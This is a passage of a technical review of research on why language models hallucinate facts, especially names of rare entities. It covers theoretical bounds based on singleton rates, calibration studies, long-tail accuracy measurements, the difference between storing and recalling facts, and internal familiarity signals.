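The proof treats the two kinds of misclassification separately. Since each half of the test counts equally, twice the misclassification rate is the share of errors the model accepts plus the share of true statements it rejects. Each accepted error has a probability above 1/|E|, so accepted errors make up at least as large a share of the model's output as they do of all errors. Now suppose the rejected true statements make up 10% of real text. A calibrated model must then give 10% of its probability to all the statements it rejects, both true ones and errors. The true ones get very little of this, at most |V|/|E| in total, because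 each has a probability of 1/|E| or less. The rest goes to errors.

The first version of the theorem had no questions in it, and no way to decline. Kalai and colleagues add both. The questions ask for arbitrary facts, and the training data may also respond with "I don't know". A question is a singleton if it appears exactly once with an actual answer, and the singleton rate is the number of such questions divided by the number of training examples, N. With 99% probability:

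error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − miscalibration

In this formula, |E| is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. Kalai and colleagues give the example that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the pretraining data, one should expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

The validity test gives the same figure. Suppose 20% of questions concern people whose birthdays the model has never seen. If the model rejects every date for them, it wrongly rejects 20% of the true statements, which is 10% of the whole test. If it accepts every date, it wrongly accepts the same number of false statements. Doubling this 10% error rate gives 20%.

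The third term makes the formula useless for small datasets. With 10,000 examples, the term is about 0.90, far more than a singleton rate of 0.20. With a billion examples, it is about 0.005.

### Why the number of wrong answers matters

Both results need a large set of plausible errors, because a model that guesses among only a few answers will often be right. The table gives the minimum error rates that the two formulas guarantee, at 99% confidence, for a perfectly calibrated model with a singleton rate of 20%. It assumes that every possible answer is equally likely and that there is so much training data that the sample-size terms vanish.

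| Question | Wrong answers | Minimum from Kalai and Vempala | Minimum from Kalai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 1 | none | none |
| Birthday | 364 | none | 19.5% |
| Surname, from 2,200 candidates | 2,199 | 6.4% | 19.9% |
| Full name, from a million candidates | 999,999 | 20.0% | 20.0% |

The older formula guarantees nothing for birthdays, the standard example of an arbitrary fact. At 99% confidence, it subtracts 300 times the ratio of true to false statements, which is 300/364, or about 0.82. The newer formula subtracts only 2/364, or about 0.005. Both formulas work better for names than for dates because there are so many possible names.

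### When an unseen fact can be guessed

The first version of the theorem assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. This isn't quite true of names, because some surnames are much more common than others. The error rate depends on how often the best available guess is right. For the chemist called Harold in the earlier example, the best guess was a common surname, which had a 0.4% chance of being right. If 20% of questions were about people like him, a model that always made the best guess would still be wrong on 19.9% of all questions. If the questions were about nationality and the best guess was right 60% of the time, the figure would fall to 8%. Surnames are therefore close enough to arbitrary for the argument to work, but some other facts about the same people aren't.

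Kalai and Vempala account for such patterns with a factor r, which measures how much more likely the most likely unseen statement is than the average one. They multiply the first of the small terms by r, and note that a model might hallucinate less about people with predictable eating habits.

Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, raise a stronger objection to the assumption. If every unseen statement were equally likely to be true, and true ones were very rare, a model could almost never discover anything. In science, however, the data makes some unseen statements much more plausible than others, and Uzunoglu and colleagues call these the frontier. If each has an even chance of being true, a model drawing from the frontier should make one discovery for every falsehood. The singleton rate would then limit discoveries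 as well as hallucinations, because both come from the probability the model gives to unseen statements.

Uzunoglu and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning two open models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and Google's Gemma 3 12B, on a real database of materials. Each model received a set of chemical elements, some desired properties and a description of the crystal structure, and had to name the exact formula. A singleton was a combination of elements that occurred once in the training set. They built training sets with singleton rates from 0 to 100% in steps of 10 points, then tested the models on materials added to the database after both models' knowledge cutoffs.

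As the singleton rate went from 0 to 100%, the share of materials that gpt-oss-20b identified in at least one of 16 attempts rose from 21.3% to 27.8%. The trend was the same for Gemma and for a second task, finding an edit to a DNA sequence. With held-out materials from the same period as the training data, gpt-oss-20b produced both more correct new formulas and more wrong ones, as the theory predicts.

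The result was different for the later materials. At every singleton rate, 98 to 99% of the model's output was already outside the training data, so that share could hardly increase, and correct formulas replaced wrong ones. Uzunoglu and colleagues attribute the difference to the change in the kinds of material. The Good–Turing estimate applies only to new text from the same source as the training data. For the same reason, counts from old articles can't be used to estimate how often names that enter the news later, such as "Ardern" in the study of outdated models, would come up.

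A model can work out a chemical formula it has never seen because formulas follow rules about how elements combine, but it has no comparable way to work out who someone's thesis adviser was. The finding that singletons help discovery therefore probably doesn't carry over to names, for which Kalai and Vempala's original assumption is more realistic. The researchers also chose the singleton rates when they selected the fine-tuning examples, so although their experiment uses real data, it doesn't show how common singletons are in a pretraining corpus.

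### Whether base models are calibrated

Kalai and colleagues give a reason to expect calibration after pretraining. Suppose a model gives too much total probability to the statements it rates above the threshold. Scaling those probabilities down by the same factor would lower the model's average surprisal, which pretraining is designed to minimise. Training should already have made such an easy improvement, provided the model is flexible enough.

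Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, tested a closely related kind of calibration in models of 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. They asked each model the same question many times and grouped the answers by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as the same answer. They used the share of answers in the largest group as the model's confidence and compared it with how often that group's answer was right.

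Base models were reliably well calibrated on all four question sets when they answered in a word or a sentence. They often weren't well calibrated when they reasoned step by step first, and models trained further to follow instructions often weren't either. Nakkiran and colleagues attribute the difference to whether a model can predict, before it starts writing, how likely it is to reach each answer. Questions that ask for a name usually have short answers, so they meet the conditions under which base models were well calibrated. The paper's measure of calibration isn't identical to the one in either theorem, but the results support the premise for base models and show why one can't simply apply the bound to a chatbot.

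Giving up calibration doesn't necessarily prevent hallucination, however. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, keep two of Kalai and Vempala's assumptions, that true statements are rare and that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. They show that under these assumptions, any model that gives some probability to statements outside its training data hallucinates with high probability, whether or not it is calibrated. A model that only repeats its training data can't hallucinate, because the theory assumes that all of that data is true.

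With these two assumptions alone, Kalai and Vempala's bound gets weaker as the training data grows and eventually guarantees nothing, which left open the possibility that enough data would solve the problem. Das and Srivastava's bounds don't depend on the amount of data, so a larger corpus helps only if it leads the model to write fewer unseen statements. Miscalibration therefore reduces errors if the model favours facts it has seen, but increases them if it favours unseen statements.

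### Adding miscalibration on purpose

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, varied both main terms of the bound in experiments. They began with bigram models, which predict each item from the previous one alone. They trained each model on 10,000 film facts from IMDb, each listing an actor, a co-star, a film, its director, its genre and its year. They varied the singleton rate from 0 to 100% by changing how unevenly the facts were repeated. As the singleton rate increased, the share of generated facts that were false rose in a nearly straight line from about 0 to about 50%.

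The hallucination rate was thus only about half the singleton rate, which the bound permits because miscalibration rose too. Some of the errors may also have occurred because the model was too simple for its task. A bigram model predicts the year from the genre alone, so it can give a film the wrong year even if the right one was in the training data. Kalai and colleagues treat such errors as a separate category.

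Miao and Kearns then counted some of the training facts one extra time, which made the models overconfident about those facts without changing the singleton rate. Doing this for about 6% of the facts halved the hallucination rate in some cases. Doing it for all of them had no effect, because the relative frequencies did not change.

They repeated the experiment with transformers, fine-tuning two sizes each of T5 and GPT-2 on 10,000 invented biographies. Every biography gave a name, birth date, home town, college, subject, job title and employer, and the singleton rate ranged from 15.5% to 99.8%. Models again hallucinated less when the singleton rate was lower. In one test, at a singleton rate of about 28%, the researchers repeated 5% of the examples ten times during the last third of training, and the smaller T5 model's hallucination rate fell by roughly 40%. In settings that used 2.5 times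 the baseline compute, the reduction reached 62%.

The results for GPT-2, whose design is closer to that of current chatbots, were weaker. Repeating examples early in training reduced its hallucinations by 8 to 10%, but repeating examples late increased its hallucinations. Repeating examples at both stages had little or no effect for any of the four models. Miao and Kearns suggest that the best time to repeat examples depends on the architecture, but they tested only two model families, both small by current standards.

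Repetition reduces errors because the model then writes the facts it knows well more often and other facts less often. Miao and Kearns also asked the T5 model for particular attributes, such as a named person's birthday. Its accuracy stayed about the same after the repetition, but would have kept improving slightly without it. A user who wants the name of one obscure chemist would gain little from this method, because the question already sets the subject. Miao and Kearns warn that a model may also start to bring up the repeated facts where they don't belong.

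Repetition had a similar effect in the materials experiment. When Uzunoglu and colleagues trained gpt-oss-20b on the same examples three or five times instead of once, calibration error grew with the singleton rate, and a higher singleton rate no longer led to more discoveries.

### Saying "I don't know"

A model can avoid all these errors by declining to answer. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a program with a calculator and a fixed database of answers, which outputs "I don't know" for everything else. It never hallucinates, but it would predict ordinary text very poorly and so fail the calibration condition.

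Including "I don't know" in the training data doesn't remove the bound either. A calibrated base model generates the phrase about as often as it appears in the training text, and that frequency has little to do with which facts the model can reproduce correctly. People who write about a chemist's life usually know the chemist's name, and those who don't seldom publish a sentence to say so. Kalai and Vempala mention a related problem with unfinished sentences. A model could still avoid a false statement by breaking off with "I have no idea", but sentences in training text rarely end this way, so a base model's rarely will.

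Kalai and colleagues reject the claim that hallucinations are inevitable, because further training can change how often a model abstains. They argue that hallucinations persist partly because of tests that reward guessing. This argument gave the *Nature* version of their paper its title, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026).

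## How accuracy falls as entities become rarer

The singleton bound covers only facts that the training data left out, so it doesn't show how accuracy changes as a fact goes from one mention to ten thousand. Researchers have measured that change by counting training documents or by using substitutes for those counts, such as Wikipedia page views. Two studies from 2022 established the basic pattern.

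### The 2022 studies

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted the training documents relevant to each question in two large sets of factual questions. A document was relevant to "In what city was the poet Dante born?" if it mentioned both Dante and Florence. They found these documents with entity-linking software, which matches names in a text to entries in a database. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around 10 relevant documents and more than 55% when there were around 10,000.

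The number of documents that mention both a question's subject and its answer is only a rough estimate of how many state the fact. When the researchers read 300 of these documents, a third contained enough information to answer the question and another 27% contained something relevant. This count still predicted accuracy better than counting mentions of only the subject or only the answer. Among questions whose subject and answer appeared together in fewer than five documents, accuracy didn't correlate with either of those single counts. So a model may have read about a person thousands of times without learning a fact that few of those documents contain.

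Kandpal and colleagues checked whether questions about rare facts are harder in themselves by looking at how well people did. Human annotators, who had the relevant Wikipedia text in front of them, were most accurate on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, so the rare questions are unlikely to have been badly worded or confusing.

They also tested for causation by training a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had many relevant documents before the removal. Both models did badly on questions that had few, so removing those documents could hardly lower accuracy further. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that models learn well-covered facts from relevant documents, but weaker evidence about why a model gets a particular rare fact wrong.

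Few developers publish their training data, so most researchers can't count the documents that mention an entity. In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) instead measured an entity's popularity by its monthly Wikipedia page views. Their benchmark, PopQA, has 14,000 questions of 16 types, such as a person's occupation or a film's director. The best version of GPT-3 answered 35% of the questions correctly, but only 19% of the 4,000 with the least popular subjects. On those 4,000, models with 6 billion and 20 billion parameters scored 15% and 16%. Larger models improved mostly on popular subjects.

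Accuracy also depended on the type of question. Models answered questions about an entity's country with high accuracy regardless of its popularity, probably because they could guess the country from the name. On questions about directors and occupations, which are harder to guess, accuracy was lower and popularity mattered more, at least for the larger models. A benchmark with many guessable questions will therefore overstate how much models know about rare entities.

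### Results from recent models

Newer models know far more, but most still do worse on rare entities, even when the questions require the same reasoning. *CommonWhy* (2026) used the same commonsense rules to build questions about well-known and rare entities, so only the entities differed. Every model it tested did worse on the rare ones.

Rarity affects some models more than others. In *Beyond Questions*, Giordano and Razniewski (2026) asked models to list everything they knew about an entity as short statements. They divided entities into three bands by the number of statements Wikidata holds about them and tested 200 from each band. Factual precision is the share of the model's statements that a reference collection of Wikipedia and web text supports. Recall is the share of facts in the collection that the model's list covers.

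| Model | Measure | Under 20 Wikidata statements | 20 to 49 | 50 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Factual precision | 75.7% | 74.5% | 79.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | Recall score | 24.2% | 28.5% | 38.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Factual precision | 51.2% | 51.0% | 63.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Recall score | 26.4% | 27.7% | 36.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | Factual precision | 51.1% | 53.3% | 54.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | Recall score | 7.5% | 5.9% | 8.1% |

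GPT-5.4 covered much more about well-known entities, but its statements about them were only slightly more reliable. DeepSeek V3.2 did better on both measures as entities became better known, mostly between the middle band and the top one. Llama 4 Scout's scores hardly changed. It covered only 8% of the reference facts even for the best-known entities, so its recall score had little room to fall. Each figure comes from a sample of 1,000 statements, and differences of three or four points could be due to chance.

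The experiment probably understates the effect of rarity, because its rarest entities weren't very rare. Each had at least ten Wikidata statements and an article of at least 2,000 characters, and a filter removed entities with ambiguous names. But some of the difference between the bands may come from the prompt, which suggested 50 to 100 facts or more for very popular subjects and perhaps 5 or 10 for less popular ones. In another experiment, raising these numbers increased GPT-5.4's recall score from 20.7% to 27.4%.

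A low recall score can also mean that a model left out facts it could have produced. At low reasoning effort, Claude Opus 4.6 left 90 of 500 entities blank and had a recall score of 17%. At high effort, it left 15 blank and its recall score rose to 31%, while its factual precision fell from 85% to 77%. The model was the same, so it must have been able to produce at least some of the facts that were missing at low effort.

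### What "rare" measures

An entity's page views, the number of statements about it in the Wikidata database, and the number of Wikipedia language editions with an article on it don't directly measure how often it appears in a model's training text. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.34 between entities' page views and how often their names appeared in 200,000 English Wikipedia articles, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. In *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?*, He, He and colleagues (2025) counted names directly in Dolma, the published training text of the OLMo models, because Wikidata and similar sources give only a partial view of what a model was trained on.

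An entity's popularity also varies with the reader's language. In *The Chronicles of RiDiC*, Braslavski, Iarosh and colleagues (2026) compared the page views of English and Chinese Wikipedia articles on the same entities. The correlation was about 0.6 for rivers and car models but only 0.16 for natural disasters.

Page views may still be the best of the easily available measures. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), the number of language editions correlated at 0.50 with whether models knew about an entity. On a subset of 78 questions with page-view data, page views correlated at 0.77, and adding the number of language editions didn't improve the prediction.

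Researchers with access to the training data still have to decide what to count. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes how often an entity appears under any name from how often it appears under one particular name. Mark Twain appears often, but less often as "Samuel Clemens", so a question that uses that name may be harder.

Other studies count how often each fact appears in the training data. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.93 between the logarithm of that count and the probability that OLMo recalls the fact correctly. In the PopQA study, the correlation between page views and accuracy reached only about 0.4, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. The PopQA figure is based on whether each individual answer was right, which varies a lot from one question to the next.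 The 0.93 is based on a probability, presumably averaged over many facts with similar counts, and averaging removes most of that variation.

### Different measures find different rare entities

*Think Before You Link* (Pengpun, Khanuja and Neubig, 2026) uses an entity-linking test in which the model sees an image and a passage in Hindi, Indonesian, Japanese, Tamil or Vietnamese, and has to give the English Wikipedia title for a marked name or phrase. In one example, a Japanese text mentions only a "cruise ship", and the image shows the name "Diamond Princess" on the hull. The researchers picked out the rarest 5% of entities in the test by each of 15 measures of rarity. On average, any two of these groups had only 37% of their entities in common.

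The table gives accuracy for CulturalPangea, previously the best model on this test, and for the researchers' system. Their system uses an 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL that reasons before answering and can search Wikipedia.

| Entities | CulturalPangea | Qwen3-VL with reasoning and search |
|---|---|---|
| All | 81.1% | 87.9% |
| Fewest page views | 43.3% | 57.5% |
| Fewest Wikidata statements | 44.1% | 66.1% |
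| Fewest language editions | 47.6% | 63.9% |

CulturalPangea did about equally badly on entities with few page views and on those with few Wikidata statements, while the new system did worse on those with few page views. These figures don't support Pengpun and colleagues' conclusion that sparse database structure causes a more severe drop in accuracy than page views would suggest. More importantly, the two groups overlap little, so a benchmark that defines rarity by page views alone will miss many entities that are just as difficult.

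Search raised the reasoning model's accuracy by 3.8 points overall and by 18.8 points on the entities with the fewest language editions. Reasoning without search did not significantly change accuracy on rare entities.

For a version of the model that doesn't reason before answering, keyword search raised accuracy by 12.6 points on the entities with the fewest language editions but lowered it by 4.9 points overall. This model searched repeatedly without evaluating the results in between, and irrelevant pages could lead it away from an answer it already had. In 2022, Mallen and colleagues similarly found that retrieved text helped on unpopular subjects but sometimes misled large models on popular ones. They therefore searched only when a subject's popularity was below a threshold, which also halved the cost of using GPT-3.

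Search still often fails to return the correct page, as it did in 72% of the best system's errors.

### Stored facts that a model can't recall

Search can supply a fact whether or not the model has stored it, so the benefit of search doesn't show which facts were missing. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish facts a model hasn't stored from facts it has stored but can't recall. This Google Research paper was the source of reports in August 2026 that leading models store 95–98% of tested facts but can't recall up to a third of them. Calderon and Yona (2026) summarised it that month in a blog post with the same title.

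The researchers extracted 2,150 facts from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles and tested 13 models on them. One fact was that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the band Love and Money with three former members of Friends Again. To test whether a model had stored this fact, the researchers gave it the article's text up to Paterson's name and asked it to continue. In a second task, they ended the text with a question about the bassist's name. The model attempted each task eight times, and they counted the fact as stored if more than half of its gradable responses to either task were correct.

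To test recall, the researchers asked four questions without the article. Two asked for the bassist and two, in reverse, asked for the band. To pass, a model had to get more than half of its gradable responses right on all four questions. The researchers ran this test with and without "thinking", in which the model writes out intermediate reasoning before it answers. They ran the storage test only without thinking, so that a model couldn't work out a fact it hadn't stored.

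Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 had stored 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall 26–34% without reasoning and 11–12% with it. The table gives Gemini 3 Pro's results for facts from the least-viewed and most-viewed fifths of articles.

| Gemini 3 Pro | Fewest page views | Most page views |
|---|---|---|
| Facts stored | 94.5% | 99.5% |
| Stored facts recalled without reasoning | 63.3% | 84.6% |
| Stored facts recalled with reasoning | 83.4% | 95.9% |

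Multiplying the first two rows shows how much each kind of failure contributes. Of 100 facts from the least-viewed articles, the model can recall about 60, has stored about 35 that it can't recall, and hasn't stored about 5. For the most-viewed articles, it can recall about 84. Differences in storage account for about 5 points of this 24-point gap, and differences in recall account for the rest.

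The definitions exaggerate this contrast, however, because a model counts as having stored a fact if it passes either of two storage tasks, but as recalling it only if it passes all four recall questions. Suppose a model has a 95% chance of passing each task on a common fact, independent of the others. It will pass at least one storage task 99.8% of the time but all four recall questions only 81% of the time. If its chance on rare facts is 90%, those figures fall to 99% and 66%. Rare facts then seem to be stored almost as well as common ones but much harder to recall, even though the model does equally well on both kinds of task.

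Other results still suggest that the distinction between storing a fact and recalling it is real. GPT-5 recalled only 82.9% of its stored facts even on the two direct questions, which ask for the same answer as the storage tasks. In models trained to reason, reasoning also recovered 40–65% of the stored facts they couldn't otherwise recall, but less than 20% of the facts they hadn't stored. We wouldn't expect such a large difference if reasoning only gave a model more chances to guess.

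The 95–98% figure covers only facts that Calderon and colleagues deliberately chose because models had probably stored them. Even the least-viewed articles they used come from Wikipedia, so the figure doesn't extend to an obscure chemist who appears in one scanned obituary.

In Google's Gemma 3 family, smaller models stored fewer facts. The share a model hadn't stored fell from 85% with 1 billion parameters to 23% with 27 billion. Failure to store facts could therefore explain much of the long-tail failure in the smaller models of 2022, even if it explains little of it in Gemini 3 Pro. It may also explain why reasoning alone did nothing for rare entities in the 8-billion-parameter entity-linking model, since reasoning can't help a model recall a name it never stored.

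*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) examined cases where two models of 7 to 8 billion parameters were confidently wrong, and ranked the possible next tokens by probability. The true answer had a median rank of 5 or 6 on common facts and 16 to 42 on PopQA's long-tail facts. A low rank doesn't prove that the model hasn't stored the answer, since a different prompt might raise its rank.

### Popularity and cause

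Popularity is correlated with other things that affect accuracy, such as shared names. Braslavski and colleagues found that rarer entities more often share a name with something else. English Wikipedia has articles on eight Colorado Rivers, and a model asked about the one in Argentina may describe the one in the United States.

An entity's fame also doesn't determine how often texts state a particular fact about it. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* gives the example of towns, which appear in news about weather and sport that never mentions when they were founded. Models gave wrong answers to 37–47% of questions about founding years and to less than 1% of questions about capitals. The study concludes that a model must see each fact itself often enough.

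Even the number of documents that mention both entities doesn't fully explain which facts a model recognises. In a study by He and colleagues, OLMo models judged statements about siblings, spouses, twin towns and neighbouring places, where swapping the two names doesn't change the meaning. One model accepted that Diego Maradona has a sibling named Raul Maradona but not that Raul has a sibling named Diego. Models generally recognised such facts more often when the more frequent name came first. The number of documents mentioning both brothers is the same for either statement, so the difference must have another cause, perhaps the order in which texts usually name them.

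The frequency of names in the training data doesn't always predict how much a model relies on memory. *MemoReason* (2026) tested an OLMo model on questions about 100 documents before and after replacing the names in them with fictitious ones. If the model had been relying on memories of the real names, its accuracy should have fallen most where those names were frequent in training. The study found no clear relationship between name frequency and the drop in accuracy (correlation −0.10, 95% confidence interval −0.25 to 0.03). This result doesn't rule out an influence of training exposure. The study also averaged the frequencies of all the replaced names in a document, which could hide the effect of one important name.

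To find out why models get rare facts wrong, researchers would need to change how often a model sees a fact in training and then test storage and recall separately. Kandpal and colleagues changed the training data but measured only whether answers were correct. Calderon and colleagues tested storage and recall separately and found that leading models have more trouble recalling facts from little-read Wikipedia articles. But they used finished models whose training data they couldn't change, so their results don't show whether the cause is fewer mentions, less varied wording or something else about those articles.

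## Why a model writes a wrong name instead of abstaining

A model that never stored a name, or stored it but can't recall it, could avoid an error by saying it doesn't know. It will do so only if the first words of that reply are probable enough relative to the names that would fit in the same place.

### From a gap to a name

In the sentence about the chemist, the next word should be a surname, and common surnames get most of the probability. The program that runs the model then outputs a surname, whether it always takes the most probable token (greedy decoding) or draws one at random according to the probabilities (sampling).

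A model has more room to abstain when it is answering a question. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a user asks for the chemist's surname, and the model gives "I", as in "I don't know", a probability of 0.1% and each common surname about 0.4%. Greedy decoding and sampling will both almost always produce a surname. If training as an assistant then raises "I" to 30% and lowers each common surname to 0.28%, greedy decoding will always abstain, because no surname comes close to 30%, but sampling will still produce a surname 70% of the time. If the model instead gives 95% to one wrong surname, it will hardly ever abstain under either method. A wrong name is therefore harder to displace when it has most of the probability than when it is one of hundreds of names with small probabilities.

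Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku behaves differently when completing a text than when answering a user. Given the unfinished sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it continued with "pickleball", although it had no information about anyone of that name. When a user asked which sport Batkin plays, it apologised and said it could find no definitive record of him.

### Stock names in fiction

The names a model favours needn't be the ones it has read most often. Requests for fiction show this because the model is free to choose the names. In *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, two characters picked at random from the same model's stories had, on average, a 7.3% chance of sharing a first name. Choosing evenly among 14 names would give about the same rate.

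For *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) collected 20,000 stories from four models, using prompts as short as "Write a story". The name Elias appeared in 26.5% of the stories, Mara in 16.7% and Elara in 13.1%. Elias occurred 2,428 times per million words, about 900 times the rate in a collection of 2,700 recent English novels.

Training data doesn't explain this in any simple way. One of the four models belongs to the OLMo 3 family, whose training text is public. Elias occurred about 4 times per million words in the fiction used to pretrain OLMo 3, and 53 times per million in the stories used for post-training, the later stages that turn a model into an assistant. Both rates are far below the rate in the generated stories. Only 3,053 of the 78,958 post-training stories contained any of the 11 stock words that Hamilton and Mimno identified, which include these three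 names and "lighthouse".

Hamilton and Mimno suspect that post-training steers models away from copyrighted characters and adult content, which are common in the other stories, but they haven't tested this. *Character-Name Concentration* reviews research with another explanation, which is that people who rate model outputs tend to prefer familiar text, and training on their ratings narrows what the model writes. In both explanations the cause is post-training, so a name's frequency in ordinary text is a poor guide to how often an assistant will invent it.

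Banning the stock names doesn't solve the problem. In *Character-Name Concentration*, models given a list of forbidden names concentrated on new ones, and the share of names found in civil registries fell by more than half. A method that tracked names across stories and penalised repeats worked much better, reducing the chance of a shared name to 0.4%. Neither study tested whether names like Elias also turn up as wrong answers to factual questions.

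### Internal signals for familiar names

To abstain on obscure people but answer questions about famous ones, a model needs some internal signal that distinguishes them. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found one in Gemma 2, a family of open Google models. A model represents each token as a long list of numbers, which we can think of as a point in space. The researchers used sparse autoencoders, programs that break these representations into directions that often have a recognisable meaning.

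They first asked the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, counted it as unknown if the model got every fact wrong, and discarded the rest. They then looked for directions that were active on the last token of known names but not on unknown ones, or the reverse, and kept those that worked for all four types of entity. One direction was active on "12 Angry Men" and another on "20 Angry Men", a film that doesn't exist.

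A signal that tracks familiarity may have no effect on what the model writes, so the researchers changed the signal to test whether it did. They asked the chat version of the smaller model 100 questions about unknown entities. The model declined almost every question when they added the unknown-entity direction to its representation of the name, and far fewer when they altered its parameters so that it could no longer use this direction. Adding the known-entity direction reduced refusals slightly. For example, the unaltered model declined a question about Wilson Brown, an invented player, but made up an answer after the researchers added that direction.

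The added signals were about twice as large as the representations they were added to, so these tests show only what the directions can do at unnatural strength. The removal test doesn't have this weakness, so it is better evidence that the model normally uses the unknown-entity direction when it declines to answer. The effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma and in Llama 3.1 8B.

Ferrando and colleagues found the directions in the base model, before any training as an assistant. Pretraining had therefore already produced a signal for unfamiliar names, and later training seems to have connected it to refusals. The signal also affects recall. When the researchers added the unknown-entity direction, later parts of the model attended less to the name, including the parts that normally retrieve facts about it.

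However, models don't necessarily report this signal accurately. When the researchers asked the smaller Gemma whether it was sure it knew an entity, it leaned towards "yes" even for entities it had got completely wrong.

Experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku suggest that it declines to answer by default. Some of its internal features, comparable to the directions in Gemma, promote replies such as "I apologize" and are active whenever a user addresses the assistant. Unfamiliar names strengthen these features. A familiar name such as Michael Jordan activates other features, for known entities, which suppress the refusal so that Claude answers "basketball". Artificially strengthening the known-entity features in the question about Michael Batkin made Claude name a seemingly random sport.

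Strengthening the features for unfamiliar names didn't make Claude decline the question about Michael Jordan, though the equivalent change made Gemma decline a question about a well-known player. The changes that did work on Claude had to be large compared with the features' normal levels, so these features probably account for only part of its behaviour.

The arrangement can fail when a name is familiar to the model but the requested fact is not. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he did not write. It declined to answer the same question about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher. Some of the features for known entities were weakly active for Karpathy, and suppressing them strongly enough made Claude decline the question about him too.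 Kandpal and colleagues' document counts suggest that such cases should be common.

### Errors about well-known subjects

Barack Obama was born in Honolulu, but a model may write Chicago because many texts mention him with that city. If the model writes that Brenda Johnston, an unknown person, was born in Portland, it is probably guessing a typical American city. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) separates these two kinds of error in Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B.

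They gave each model 12,293 unfinished sentences about entities from Wikidata. For every wrong answer, they blocked the attention that carries information from the subject's name to the position where the answer begins, then measured how much the model's probabilities changed. A large change means the answer depended on the subject. They called an error "associated" if the change was larger than the average for correct answers, and "unassociated" otherwise.

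Llama made 8,787 errors, of which 1,406 were associated errors. The proportion depended strongly on how many page views the subject had. For the least popular subjects, 5% of answers were correct, 1% were associated errors and 94% were unassociated errors. For the most popular, the figures were 52%, 14% and 34%. The error rate for the most popular subjects was about half that for the least popular, but associated errors made up 29% of their errors, compared with about 1% for the least popular. Rarity can't explain the associated errors, because the model made them more often about subjects it had probably read more about.

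Even among the most popular subjects, unassociated errors were more than twice as common as associated ones. The cutoff may exaggerate this difference because it is the average for correct answers. Some correct answers must fall below that average, so an error below it may also have drawn on something the model had learned about the subject.

The model also spreads its probability differently in the two kinds of error. When asked to name an unfamiliar person's father, it gave some probability to many names. When it relied on an association, it concentrated its probability on a few answers, much as it does when it is right. Token probability therefore separated unassociated errors from correct answers well, but did no better than chance with associated errors.

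Cheang and colleagues then trained Llama to decline questions. In one version, they gave it 1,000 unassociated errors as examples to decline and 1,000 correct answers as examples to keep. On new questions, the model declined 82% of those that had led to unassociated errors, but only 28% of those that had led to associated ones. It also declined 29.5% of the questions it had previously answered correctly. When they trained it on associated errors instead, it declined only 33% of new questions of that kind. Training can thus teach a model to abstain on unfamiliar names, though it loses some correct answers, but it does much less to stop errors like placing Obama's birth in Chicago.

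### Near-certain wrong answers after post-training

Models can also give a wrong name a very high probability when the subject is obscure. *The Alignment Paradox* compared five base models of 7 to 14 billion parameters with their post-trained versions on 22,267 questions from PopQA and TriviaQA. The base models each gave between 38 and 104 wrong answers whose tokens had an average probability of at least 95%, while the post-trained versions each gave between 560 and 2,061.

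Post-training also made the models more confident when they were right, so we need the share of confident answers that were wrong, rather than the raw counts, to judge how far one can trust a confident answer. That share was 3–4% for the base models, which is what we would expect from well-calibrated models, and 10–26% for the post-trained versions.

The study reports that confident errors became 10 to 35 times as common, but this range is rough. The figure of 35 comes from one table, where Qwen3-8B went from 50 confident errors to 1,768. Another table shows the same model going from 92 to 924, a tenfold increase. The 95% threshold is also less strict than it sounds. It applies to the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so a four-token name can reach it when the probability of the whole name is only 81%.

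In the main prompts, the researchers asked for "only the entity name", which discourages abstention. In a separate test, they told a model to answer "I do not know" if it wasn't completely confident. This removed only 5.6% of the confident errors, and the model kept just 65% of its correct answers. Sampling ten new answers at a moderate level of randomness didn't help much either, because Mistral-7B repeated the same wrong entity for 68% of its confident errors.

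The next table adds detail to the earlier median ranks. It gives the rank of the true answer's first token in 500 confident errors from each of two models.

| Model and questions | Median rank | In the top 5 | Outside the top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, PopQA | 42 | 20.9% | 34.7% |
| Mistral-7B, TriviaQA | 6 | 46.1% | 8.3% |
| Qwen-8B, PopQA | 16 | 28.1% | 19.0% |
| Qwen-8B, TriviaQA | 5 | 55.8% | 6.3% |

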